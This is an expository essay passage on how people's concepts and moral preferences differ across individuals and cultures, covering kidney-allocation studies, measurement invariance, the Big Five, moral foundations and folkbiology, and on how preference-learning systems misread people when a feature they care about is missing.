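Many people probably care about some features that they do not think of unprompted. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public, first asking which features should count and then going through a list of further candidates. Twelve of the 20 considered dependents relevant, compared with 18 in 100 in the earlier survey. The comparison is rough because the samples and questions differed, but the gap is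 what we would expect if many people care about dependents without thinking of them unprompted. Freedman and colleagues anticipated this, remarking that perhaps 30 of their participants would have said yes to criminal record if asked directly.

The interviewees also defined the features differently. Some treated dependents as a yes-or-no matter, because they thought losing a parent is terrible whether one child suffers it or two. Two thought that dependents mattered only if they were young. Some saw time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others as suffering already endured, and others as a place in a fair queue. Several thought it became important only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. These people would have filled in a "years on the waiting list" column differently, even though a modeller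 might treat it as a single feature. Half of the interviewees used a threshold or some other non-linear version of a feature.

Interviewees also had rules for leaving features out. Some ignored features they considered irrelevant, such as how many hours a patient could work after the transplant. Others ignored a feature they cared about because the two patients differed too little on it, or because both had passed a threshold. One person compared years of life gained first and considered dependents only if the years were close.

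That last rule causes trouble for any model that gives each patient a score. Suppose that "close" means within four years, and consider three imaginary patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 17 | 1 |
| Z | 14 | 2 |

X and Y are close, so Y gets the kidney because of the dependent. Y and Z are also close, so Z is preferred to Y. But X and Z are six years apart, so X is preferred to Z. These preferences form a circle, so no set of scores can represent them. The pooled list of features from the previous section does not help, however long it is, because it assumes that each person has a score for every option. In a real interview this person might notice the circle and revise the rule, but the rule is a natural one.

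### Disagreeing with oneself

Some apparent differences between people may come from individuals changing their minds. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, including six that appeared in every session. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave enough answers to analyse. They almost never changed their answer when one patient was the obvious choice, but in the three controversial pairs about 13% of answers went against the person's usual choice.

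Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and checked how often pairs of models would pick the same patient. Since models trained on small samples disagree for purely statistical reasons, the researchers invented a decision-maker who followed a fixed rule without any slips, and trained models on those choices too. The average agreement was as follows:

| Models compared | First study | Second study |
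|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88% | 89% |
| Same person, different sessions | 81% | 80% |
| Different people | 75% | 73% |

By these figures, people differ from one another only slightly more than they differ from themselves on another day, but this probably understates the difference between people. The models in the bottom row used all of a person's sessions, while those in the other rows used one session each, so the bottom row should contain less statistical error. Every participant also saw the same four or five features, so the models could not include any feature that someone wanted but the screen did not show.

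In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions. Participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. About half belonged to groups that came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought by making choices and then stuck to it. The researchers point out that an AI system should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow changes that come from working out a view, but that records of choices do not show which has occurred. In the interviews, 4 of the 20 people also changed their opinions as they talked, in some cases about whether a feature was relevant at all.

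Other disagreements appear because researchers insist on an answer. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked two groups which of two patients should get a kidney in 15 cases, and let only one group choose to flip a coin. That group chose the coin in 30% of its answers. When its members did pick a patient, they picked the less popular one 11% of the time, compared with 17% in the group that had to pick. So perhaps a third of the dissent in the group without the coin came from people who would rather not have chosen.

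Instability and indecision therefore explain much of the disagreement in choices, especially in close cases. They explain the interviews much less well, because someone who explains why one orphan is as bad as two is not making a slip, even if the same person might give a different explanation next month.

### Ignoring a feature or giving it a low weight

A model that allows for people using thresholds and leaving features out has predicted their choices little better than a weighted sum. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, tested such a model on the data of Boerstler and colleagues. It learns a separate rule for each feature, such as "any dependents at all", and then adds up the results. It predicted 90% of choices in both studies, while a weighted sum predicted 90% in one and 89% in the other. Even with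 simulated people whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar shortcuts, the new model got 89% right and the weighted sum 85%. The new model is more informative because it shows where a person's threshold lies, but choices alone give little reason to prefer it.

Economists have the same difficulty with choice experiments, in which people choose between, for example, journeys that differ in price, time and comfort. Many respondents appear to ignore some of these features, or attributes. Economists call this attribute non-attendance. Hess and Hensher (2010) found that people who said they had ignored an attribute often still responded to it in their choices, though less than other people did. People who say they ignored an attribute may often mean that they gave it little weight.

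Another method is to estimate from people's choices how many of them ignore an attribute. The usual model sorts respondents into a group that gives the attribute zero weight and a group that shares some other weight. Hess, Stathopoulos and colleagues (2013) explain in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much* that someone who gives the attribute a small weight will often fit better in the zero-weight group. When they let weights vary more freely in three data sets, the estimated share of people who ignored an attribute fell substantially, in some cases to zero.

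Ignoring a feature is hard to distinguish from giving it a small weight. Suppose that two options differ by one unit of a single feature. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who ignores the feature will choose the option with more of it 50% of the time, and someone who gives it a weight of 0.1 will choose that option 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing these two people with reasonable confidence would take about 1,500 such choices, but the most diligent participants in the kidney studies made 600.

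An experimenter can speed this up by making the difference larger. If the options differ by ten units, the person with the low weight will choose the option with more of the feature 73% of the time, and the person who ignores the feature will still choose it 50% of the time. This works for prices, but not for a patient's number of young children, because no patient has 30. It also fails for the interviewees who dismissed only small differences, because they would start considering the feature once the gap was large enough, and would then look like people who had always given it a low weight.

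## How far do concepts differ between cultures?

Americans disagree about whether a seal is graceful, and people from different continents might share even less. But people in two countries can answer a survey differently even when they have the same concepts. The translation may be poor, one group may have little practice with questionnaires, or the groups may give the same concepts different weights. Psychologists separate some of these possibilities by testing for measurement invariance, which means checking whether the same questions measure the same thing in each group.

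The test relies on patterns in people's answers. When people who say they love parties also tend to call themselves talkative, researchers infer that both answers reflect one underlying trait, or factor, such as extraversion. In the usual model, person $i$ in group $g$ answers question $j$ with

$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jg} + \lambda_{jg}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the person's level on the factor and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_{jg}$ is how much the answer rises when the level rises by one unit. The intercept $\tau_{jg}$ is the typical answer of someone whose level is zero, and researchers usually set zero at the average level. Both have the subscript $g$ because they may differ between groups.

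Suppose researchers ask people in a cool city and a hot city how much they want seats, shade, lamps and open views in a public square, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the cool city, people who want seats tend to want shade as well, and people who want lamps tend to want open views. The researchers call the factor behind the first pair comfort and the factor behind the second pair safety. They can then compare the hot city with the cool one in three steps.

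Configural invariance requires the same questions to group into the same factors in each group of people. It would fail if people in the hot city who want seats tended to want lamps and not shade, perhaps because they sit outside only after sunset. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, failure means either that the groups have different constructs or that different questions measure the same constructs. In both cases, researchers cannot compare the groups' scores.

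Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. It would fail if a one-unit rise in concern for comfort raised the answer about seats by 0.8 in the cool city and by only 0.4 in the hot one. The questions would still group in the same way, but the answer about seats would depend less on concern for comfort in the hot city.

Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Suppose the loading for shade is 0.8 in both cities, but the intercept is 3 in the cool city and 4 in the hot one because everybody wants shade in the heat. Someone whose concern for comfort is one unit above average will answer 3.8 in the cool city and 4.8 in the hot one. The raw answers would suggest that people in the hot city care more about comfort, even though the difference comes from the heat.

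A configural failure therefore suggests different concepts, while a failure at either later step suggests the same concepts used differently. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, which compares Poles with Americans, explains that comparing averages requires scalar invariance. Saying that one culture gives a value more weight than another is a comparison of averages. Researchers therefore need the strictest form of the test before they can compare cultures using the usual model of value disagreement, in which features are shared but weights differ.

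The test can mislead in both directions. The hot city may fail it even if people there think of comfort exactly as others do, because their evening habits make the questions group differently. A factor describes how the members of a group differ from one another, and *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* reports the argument that it need not describe any individual member. Cities with different concepts may also pass, because people can answer only what they are asked. If no question covered the memory of a market, both cities could pass all three steps even if people in one of them cared about little else.

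### Whose questions?

Anthropologists and psychologists distinguish emic from etic descriptions of a culture. The linguist Kenneth Pike took the terms from "phonemic" and "phonetic". An emic study of personality starts from the words local people use to describe one another, while an etic study applies categories that researchers have already found elsewhere. In 1969 the psychologist John Berry warned of what he called an imposed etic, where researchers apply their own culture's categories to other cultures and assume without checking that those categories are universal.

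In the 1990s, Fanny Cheung and her colleagues built a Chinese personality inventory partly from Chinese novels, proverbs and everyday descriptions of people. They found a factor, later called Interpersonal Relatedness, that covers harmony, saving face and the exchange of favours. It did not match any of the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) that most personality researchers use. However, when Lin and Church gave the inventory to Americans in 2004, they found a similar factor among those of European descent. Western questionnaires had apparently missed it because they lacked suitable questions. So the Chinese research is good evidence that an imported list of traits can leave something out, but weaker evidence that only Chinese people have the missing concept.

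The choice of method can change the result even within one country. Gurven, von Rueden and colleagues point out in *How Universal Is the Big Five?* that translated questionnaires find a neuroticism factor in Italy, while studies that start from Italian adjectives do not. Defenders of the Big Five reply that a language need not have an adjective for every trait. That is a fair point, but it also means neither method directly reveals people's concepts.

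### The Big Five in the Amazon

Researchers have found the Big Five personality traits in more than 50 societies, though mostly among students and city dwellers. Gurven and colleagues looked for them among the Tsimane, who farm, hunt and fish in the Bolivian Amazon. An interviewer read 43 questions aloud to 632 adults, who had about one year of schooling on average. Their answers did not fall into the five expected groups. On a measure of how consistently people answer the questions about a trait, conscientiousness scored 0.69 and neuroticism only 0.31, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Two factors fitted their answers better, one for being sociable and helpful and the other for working hard.

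The questions were hard to translate. Tsimane has no word for art, so the researchers asked about people who do not like to play music, sing, tell stories or draw. They dropped a question about having an active imagination because they could not find a phrase that people understood consistently. But the least reliable questions were all reverse-scored, such as "is reserved" on the extraversion scale, where agreeing lowers the score. Removing all 16 reverse-scored questions brought three of the five traits up to the usual standard of reliability, which suggests that the problem was partly due to people's habits in answering questions. The five-trait model still fit the answers poorly, and it fit no better when 430 people rated their spouses instead of themselves.

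*Challenges to capture the big five personality traits in non-WEIRD populations* (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2019) gives a strong reason to doubt that culture explains such results. It compares face-to-face surveys in 14 low- and middle-income countries with online personality tests taken by 198,356 people from the same countries. Each data set was given a congruence score for how closely it matched the American pattern, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0.85 is fair. The face-to-face surveys averaged 0.73 and the online tests 0.90. The gap was about as wide in countries such as Colombia, where both groups could answer in the same language.

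The online respondents were young and well educated, and they may share more of American culture than their neighbours do, so the comparison does not rule culture out. It does show that people living in Colombia or Kenya can produce the Big Five, and that schooling and the presence of an interviewer could matter a great deal. Gurven and colleagues had found no better fit among Tsimane with some schooling, but judging by the average for the whole sample, those people had only about three years of it.

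Larger samples give similar results. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* describes a study of nearly representative samples from 19 countries, in which a short Big Five questionnaire passed the configural step well and the metric step acceptably but did not fully pass the scalar step. The questionnaire was more reliable in countries with higher educational achievement. A 2026 review, *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, reports metric invariance across 31 countries for every trait except neuroticism, but notes that questions about openness load less consistently in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia.

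Even the Tsimane data can support a universalist reading. Van der Linden, Dunkel and colleagues, including Gurven and von Rueden, found a single broad factor in these data and interpreted it as social effectiveness (*How Universal Is the General Factor of Personality?*, 2018). People who scored high on this factor also seemed more socially engaged to the interviewer, and their spouses tended to rate them high as well.

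The researchers report that in everyday speech, the Tsimane often contrast laziness with both hard work and generosity in helping others, which a Big Five questionnaire would assign to separate traits. This hints at the concepts the Tsimane use in place of the Big Five, which the Big Five's poor fit alone does not establish. A study based on the Tsimane's own concepts (an emic study) could start from this contrast.

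### One concept of fairness or two?

Cultures differ about which acts are wrong. In 1987, the anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that Brahmins in India thought it immoral for a son to eat meat or cut his hair in the ten days after his father's death. The rule concerns the pollution that a death brings. Shweder later distinguished three ethics: autonomy, which concerns harm and rights; community, which concerns duties to one's group; and divinity, which concerns purity and the sacred. On this account, a Westerner who sees nothing wrong with the haircut may be missing the feature that makes it wrong for the son.

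Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and others developed partly from Shweder's work, lists five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. According to *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026), the theory posits universal moral domains whose relative importance varies between cultures. On this view, Westerners have the concept of purity but give it little weight.

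The theory's original questionnaire has a mixed record on the invariance test. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of Iran and the United States in which it failed all three steps, including the configural one. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The researchers had also struggled to translate some questions, including one about acts that are wrong because they are "unnatural". But the five factors did not appear in a British study either, so the failure in Iran is poor evidence that Iranians have different moral concepts. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports that a short version of the questionnaire produced the five factors in data from 30 societies, but with different loadings in WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries. That would pass the configural step and fail the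 metric one.

Atari and colleagues responded by revising the list to divide fairness into equality, which calls for equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which calls for rewards that match people's contributions. Suppose two neighbours are paid $60 to clear a square, and one works four hours while the other works two. An equal split gives them $30 each, and a proportional split gives them $40 and $20. Supporters of either split could agree that the government should treat everyone fairly, and a question along those lines in the first draft did not clearly belong to either new factor. Equality and proportionality are also not opposite ends of one scale, since someone can want both to reward merit and to reduce inequality.

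Researchers drew on 25 populations for the new questionnaire and tested its questions in local languages. In a sample of 3,902 people from 19 of those populations, the six factors held up well, though which concerns were most closely connected to the rest varied from place to place. But the researchers had fixed the six headings at the start. They cut 116 questions to 36, dropping some because they did not fit their heading in at least one country. This is sensible for comparing populations, but it makes a finding of shared concepts more likely, because a question that people in Ecuador group differently from people in China may be dropped. The respondents were also "educated enough to complete the surveys online", according to the researchers, quoted in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024).

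*The immorality of too much money*, a 2025 study of attitudes to wealth in 20 nations, used the revised questionnaire. In Belgium, people answered the questions about equality consistently, with a reliability of 0.88, but reliability was only 0.68 for the questions about proportionality and purity. Splitting fairness into equality and proportionality still seems an improvement. However, the original category was too broad everywhere, so splitting it does little to show that whole cultures have different concepts of fairness.

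### Values found almost everywhere

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz made perhaps the best case for a universal list of values. He arranged ten values in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. People who prize power, for instance, tend to prize achievement and to care less about universalism, the concern for the welfare of all people and for nature. Schwartz and his collaborators found roughly this arrangement in dozens of countries. To guard against an imposed etic, they had researchers in 18 countries add values that they thought the survey had missed in early tests. The additions fell within the ten regions already on the circle.

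This is much better evidence than a translated questionnaire that passes the test without anyone checking what it omits. But the local researchers were academics and could have overlooked the same things as Schwartz. *The Big Five and Big Two personality factors in Mongolia* also cites a finding that Schwartz's model replicates less well in societies with low economic development. As with the Big Five, this could mean that people there organise their values differently or that the surveys work less well.

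In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse used ethnographers' reports on 60 societies, rather than surveys, to find moral judgments about seven kinds of cooperation: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting others' property. Of 962 judgments, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where stealing openly could be admirable because it showed that the thief was not afraid of others.

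Bad translation or unfamiliarity with rating scales can hardly explain such a lopsided count, although most of the ethnographers were outsiders who described what they saw in their own terms. The finding shows that people nearly everywhere approve of these seven things, but not that they draw the boundaries in the same places. Two societies can both praise helping kin and disagree about whether a third cousin is kin, or both praise fair division and each use a different one of the two rules that Atari and colleagues distinguish. A society may also have moral rules beyond these seven, such as the Brahmin rule about haircuts, which does not depend on cooperation. The evidence from Curry and colleagues therefore makes it hard to believe that any society lacks the basic features of cooperation, but societies could still differ considerably in other respects.

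### What a word covers

Some differences appear only when researchers let people supply their own examples. In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel and colleagues asked Chinese and Western participants for examples of behaviour they would call immoral. Westerners tied the word closely to harm. Chinese participants were more likely to use it for uncivilised behaviour, such as spitting in the street, than for exceptionally harmful acts.

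The Chinese participants may use the Chinese word for "immoral" much as an English speaker uses "uncouth", and describe murder as a crime, so their answers don't show that they thought spitting worse than murder. If the difference is only in what the word means, the two groups could agree entirely about how bad each act is. But a survey that asked both groups the same question, in a correct dictionary translation, would collect judgments of harm in one country and of civility in the other.

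Languages also divide up emotions differently. Jackson and colleagues, in *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (2019), studied 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages. They looked for words that cover two concepts, assuming that speakers see such concepts as related. For example, Persian has one word for both grief and regret, while Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, has one for grief and anxiety. These connections varied considerably between 20 language families, and nearby families had more similar patterns. Yet every family separated pleasant emotions from unpleasant ones, and exciting emotions from calm ones.

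One bad translator can't explain variation across so many languages, but it is less certain how much the variation reveals about the speakers. English speakers use "funny" for both amusing and strange things, and they can still tell the two apart. A shared word is evidence that people once found two ideas similar, and perhaps that they still find it easy to move from one to the other.

### Two groups who fish the same waters

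Universalists have the most evidence on plants and animals. People everywhere classify them in broadly similar ways, probably because living things fall into fairly obvious groups. Atran, Estin and colleagues also found that Itza' Maya from the Guatemalan rainforest and people raised in Michigan both favour the level of "oak" or "robin" over the broader level of "tree" or "bird" when they generalise about plants and animals.

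However, people can sort things into similar groups for different reasons. In 1997, López and colleagues asked Itza' Maya and Michigan students to sort mammals. Both groups' categories matched scientific ones fairly well, but the students relied heavily on size, while the Itza' considered more physical features and also how the animals live. The Itza' also knew far more about the animals, and experts in any culture tend to think more about ecology, so the study could not separate the effects of culture and expertise.

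Medin, Ross and colleagues, in *Folkbiology of Freshwater Fish*, removed this confusion by comparing two groups of experts in Wisconsin. One consisted of 16 Menominee, members of a Native American people, and the other of 16 European Americans from the neighbouring county. They had fished for about 40 years on average, in similar ways and for largely the same fish. Each expert sorted the names of up to 44 local species into groups that "go together by nature" and explained the groups. The sorts themselves were similar, and each group's agreed with scientific taxonomy to about the same degree, with correlations of 0.60 and 0.62. The explanations differed much more:

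| Type of explanation | Menominee | European American |
|---|---|---|
| Biological family or physical form | 33% | 62% |
| Ecology, such as living in rivers | 40% | 6% |
| Human goals, such as sport or bait | 27% | 32% |

Twelve of the European Americans, but only five of the Menominee, had a category for undesirable or "garbage" fish. Only the European Americans put suckers in it. "Garbage fish" is a thick concept, since people who use it both describe a fish and dismiss it.

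In a second experiment, participants judged whether each of 21 species affects each of the others, answering 420 questions in about an hour. The Menominee reported a relation in 62% of cases and the European Americans in 46%. Many of the relations that only the Menominee tended to mention involved eggs or young fish. For instance, a European American might say that northern pike eat walleye but not mention that a large walleye can eat a small pike.

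The European Americans evidently knew a good deal about ecology that they did not use when they had to answer quickly. When Medin and colleagues asked both groups to sort fish by where they live, the difference between the groups disappeared. It also largely disappeared when they repeated 34 of the earlier questions about a year later, allowing around 30 seconds for each instead of 6 to 10. For these pairs, the European Americans' average rose from 17.3 relations to 29.3, and the Menominee's from 28.3 to 32.6. With only 14 people in each group, a modest difference could have gone undetected, and some had answered the same questions before.

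Bad translation, education and expertise explain this cultural difference less well than they explain the others. But both groups had the ecological concepts, so the difference is in which concepts come to mind. It would be hard to model with one fixed list of features. Leaving ecology off the European Americans' list would predict their answers to the quick questions fairly well but fail on the slow ones. Giving ecology a small, constant weight for them would not explain why they caught up when they had more time.

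In *Why Folkbiology Matters*, Medin, Ross and colleagues (2006) studied what these communities think of each other amid a long dispute over Native American fishing rights. The experts in both groups had much the same knowledge and shared many attitudes to fishing practices, though they organised them around different ethical principles. Yet they believed that the groups were very different, and European Americans had an especially exaggerated view of the Menominee. These neighbours seem to have overestimated their differences, whereas people in the American study of animals and politicians overestimated how many others shared their concepts.

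## What goes wrong when a system assumes that people share its concepts?

People can use different concepts for the same task, whether they are neighbours or live in different countries, but a system that learns from their choices usually has a single list of features. If someone cares about something that is not on the list, the system cannot record it. Instead, it finds the weights on its listed features that best reproduce the person's choices, and treats those weights as what the person wants. This is how the modeller who listed only shade and lighting came to believe that Chen dislikes both. Few people would believe that for long, but the mistake is more dangerous when the inferred weight looks sensible and predicts well.

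### A good fit for the wrong reason

Suppose that Ben cares only about sightlines and that the city's system measures only lighting. Let $z$ be a square's sightlines and $x$ its lighting, both measured in standard deviations from the average. In the squares Ben has judged so far, those with better sightlines tend to be better lit, with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear estimate of $z$ from $x$ is then $0.8x$. If Ben scores squares by $z$, the system will infer that he gives lighting a weight of 0.8, when his actual weight on it is zero.

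Now let the system predict which of two squares Ben will choose. If the features are normally distributed and Ben always takes the square with better sightlines, the system is right with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation. For $\rho = 0.8$ this is about 80%, which would satisfy many developers.

The city then uses the system in an older district, where it has put the brightest lamps in the most enclosed squares to make up for the lack of a view. The correlation between lighting and sightlines there is −0.5. The system still predicts that Ben will choose the better-lit square, and it is right only 33% of the time, which is worse than chance. It does more harm if it picks designs for him. Designs two standard deviations above average for lighting get a predicted score of 1.6, but their sightlines are on average one standard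 deviation below the mean. Collecting more of Ben's choices in the first district would not have helped, because it would only have made the estimate of 0.8 more precise.

### Colour instead of size

In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) produced this kind of reversal with simulated robots. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and during training the larger cube was always the same colour within each task. The researchers then swapped the colours. The accuracy of reward models that used camera images fell from 83% to 17% when the task was to pick up the cube, and from 100% to 5% when it was to pull it. A complete swap changes the correlation from 1 to −1, so the formula predicts a fall from 100% to 0% for a model that uses only colour. In the pushing task, accuracy fell only to 61%, which suggests that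 this model had also learned something about size.

Size was visible in every image, but another feature explained the training choices equally well, so nothing in those choices led these models to use size. Giving a system more inputs therefore does not guarantee that it will use the feature people care about.

Reward models for text make similar mistakes. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes a puzzle where the model must find the odd one out among five foods. A model trained on sets of four fruits and one other food can succeed by choosing whatever is not a fruit. That rule doesn't help with four vegetables and a dessert, where nothing is a fruit, and models trained this way often did no better on new categories than the 20% expected from guessing. In ordinary use, the misleading feature is often length. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) cites evidence that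 reward models favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful.

A system can also go wrong when it and its user use the same word for different things, as Ana and Ben did with "welcoming". *Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) looked for cases where an instruction changed a language model's output in ways people would not expect. Llama 3 8B wrote dishonest articles when asked to make them "enthusiastic", and Mistral 7B made text more harassing when asked to make it "witty". Both are small, older models, so newer ones may do better on these words.

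### Mistaking ignorance for preference

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, gave the problem a formal treatment using inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, which says how good each outcome is, and finds behaviour that earns as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward. If $\zeta$ is the path someone took, $R$ a possible reward and $T$ the rules for what each move leads to, then

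$$P(R \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, T)\, P(R)$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that someone who wanted $R$ would have taken each of these steps. To calculate it, the observer assumes that the person planned with the true rules $T$. But people often plan with a construal that leaves some details out. Rane and colleagues therefore replace $T$ with the rules as the person construes them, $\tilde T$, and infer these together with the reward:

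$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\, P(R, \tilde T)$$

In their example, Alice wants a coffee and would much rather go to a bakery than to a fast-food restaurant. She can reach the bakery only by cutting through a building, which she does not realise is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes that she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

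An example with invented probabilities shows how the second formula avoids this. Suppose an observer watches Alice make three trips. On the first, the bakery is on the open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is in a courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Assume that she goes to her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places, and that when she thinks she can reach only one, she always goes there.

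| What Alice prefers and knows | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery, knows the shortcuts | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Bakery, does not know them | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.950 |
| Fast food, knows the shortcuts | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| Fast food, does not know them | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.050 |

An observer who takes her knowledge for granted compares only the first and third rows, and puts the chance that she prefers the bakery at 5%. An observer who starts with all four rows equally likely puts it at 91%.

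This depends heavily on the first trip. After the other two trips alone, the second observer would put the chance at 35%, while the first would put it below 1%. So an observer who models the construal may gain only a well-founded doubt until Alice faces a choice that distinguishes between the explanations. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several rewards are typically compatible with the same behaviour even when the observer has the right model of how the person plans. Letting the construal vary adds further candidates.

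Rane and colleagues tested both kinds of inference on simulated walkers in three mazes. The mazes contained blue blocks, some with light-blue "notches" that a walker could pass through. The two methods did equally well when the walker understood the notches. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal but did not understand the notches, so it reached that goal in only one of the three mazes. Inferring only the reward led to the confident but wrong conclusion that this walker preferred the yellow goal, while joint inference correctly identified pink.

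*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for language-model agents that had been told what to prefer. Estimating the agents' preferences on the assumption that they planned optimally gave worse predictions of their choices than estimating the preferences and the flaws in their decision-making together.

### How large can the error be?

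Rane and colleagues also give a limit on the damage:

$$|v_{\text{joint}} - v_{\text{reward only}}| \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

The left side is the gap in total reward, on the real task, between a learner that allows for construals and one that does not. On the right, $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward for one step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that multiplies a reward for each step of delay. The last term is the largest disagreement, over all positions $s$ and moves $a$, between what a move really leads to and what the person thinks it leads to. It is 0 if the two always agree and 2 if the person is certain of an outcome that never happens. The limit rises with the size of the largest reward, with the size of the misunderstanding and, most steeply, with how far ahead the person plans.

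The theorem comes from Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), who developed it in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* with cases in mind such as a self-driving car that learns from experts driving a different car. Rane and colleagues treat a person with a mistaken picture as an expert in a different world. Viano and colleagues show that the bound is tight, so no lower one would hold in every case. It is still an upper limit, so the error can be large but doesn't have to be.

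The theorem's bound is uninformative in Alice's case. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and she takes an open door for a wall, the bound is 180 times $R_{\max}$. Total reward always lies within 10 times $R_{\max}$ of zero, so no two learners could differ by more than 20 times $R_{\max}$ anyway. With this $\gamma$, the bound is informative only when the disagreement is below about 0.22. The mazes are therefore better evidence than the theorem that ignoring construals matters.

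### Do people make the same mistake?

Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants replays of the walkers' paths to find out whether people do better than the simpler method. Participants said whether each walker had realised that notches were passable and whether the walker preferred the pink goal. In three of the four cases, 98% or 99% identified the preferred goal correctly. In the hardest case, 70% did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the joint method and at 0.76 with those of the method that inferred only rewards, but these correlations are very uncertain because there were only four cases.

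The participants could take a walker's construal into account, but the instructions had told them that notches are hard to see and that a goal may seem inaccessible to someone who overlooks them. The study therefore does not show how many people would have thought of this unprompted. Even with the hint, thirty per cent got the hardest case wrong.

Alice lacks a detail that the observer has, so the observer can recover her picture by deleting details from a complete map. The joint method would fail for Chen, as the simpler one does, because no simplification of the system's map, which shows only shade and lighting, will contain the memory of the market. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that they knew in advance which features the construals might involve, and that real settings have countless more.

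### Can a robot notice that a feature is missing?

A system may not be able to guess which feature it lacks, but it might detect that none of the features on its list explains what a person is doing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) builds a test on this idea. It uses a number $\beta$ for how closely someone's behaviour follows a given set of weights. In the Bradley-Terry formula, this would mean multiplying the gap between two scores by $\beta$. At 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they always take the higher-scoring option. Researchers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but in this test the robot estimates it along with the weights. If $\beta$ is low for every possible set of weights, the robot probably lacks the feature that the person cares about.

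In one experiment, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup to a table. The robot's features were the efficiency of the movement, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high $\beta$. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, a distance that was not among the robot's features, $\beta$ was low for all weights.

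When someone corrects the robot by pushing its arm as it moves, the robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its known features by the same amount. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table will push straight down. A sideways push or a twist that happens to lower the cup takes more effort than necessary, so the robot infers that it was probably meant for something else. In another study with 12 people, a robot with a fixed $\beta$ treated attempts to turn the cup upright as information about its height above the table, and began to move erratically. A robot that estimated $\beta$ mostly ignored these pushes and ended up closer to the behaviour people wanted. The two robots did about equally well when the feature people were correcting was one they knew.

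A robot that ignores a push it cannot explain avoids learning the wrong lesson, but it leaves the cup tilted. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working alongside someone could instead stop and ask. Asking matters even more when a system learns from a whole city, because if it discards every choice it cannot explain, it will ignore the residents whose concepts differ most from its own, including Chen.

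### Noise or a missing feature?

The test fails when a known feature happens to explain the behaviour. Bobu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the participants in a different position, so that some of the paths that avoided their bodies also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This was the same kind of mistake as in the calculation about Ben, and the test did not detect it. Other participants took paths that avoided their bodies but passed near the laptop, and combining all 12 lowered the robot's confidence again.

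More demonstrations help only if they vary in ways that distinguish what matters from what doesn't. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) placed a cup beside a laptop and generated corrections that moved a robot arm away from both. None of the models they tested could learn from these corrections that only the laptop mattered.

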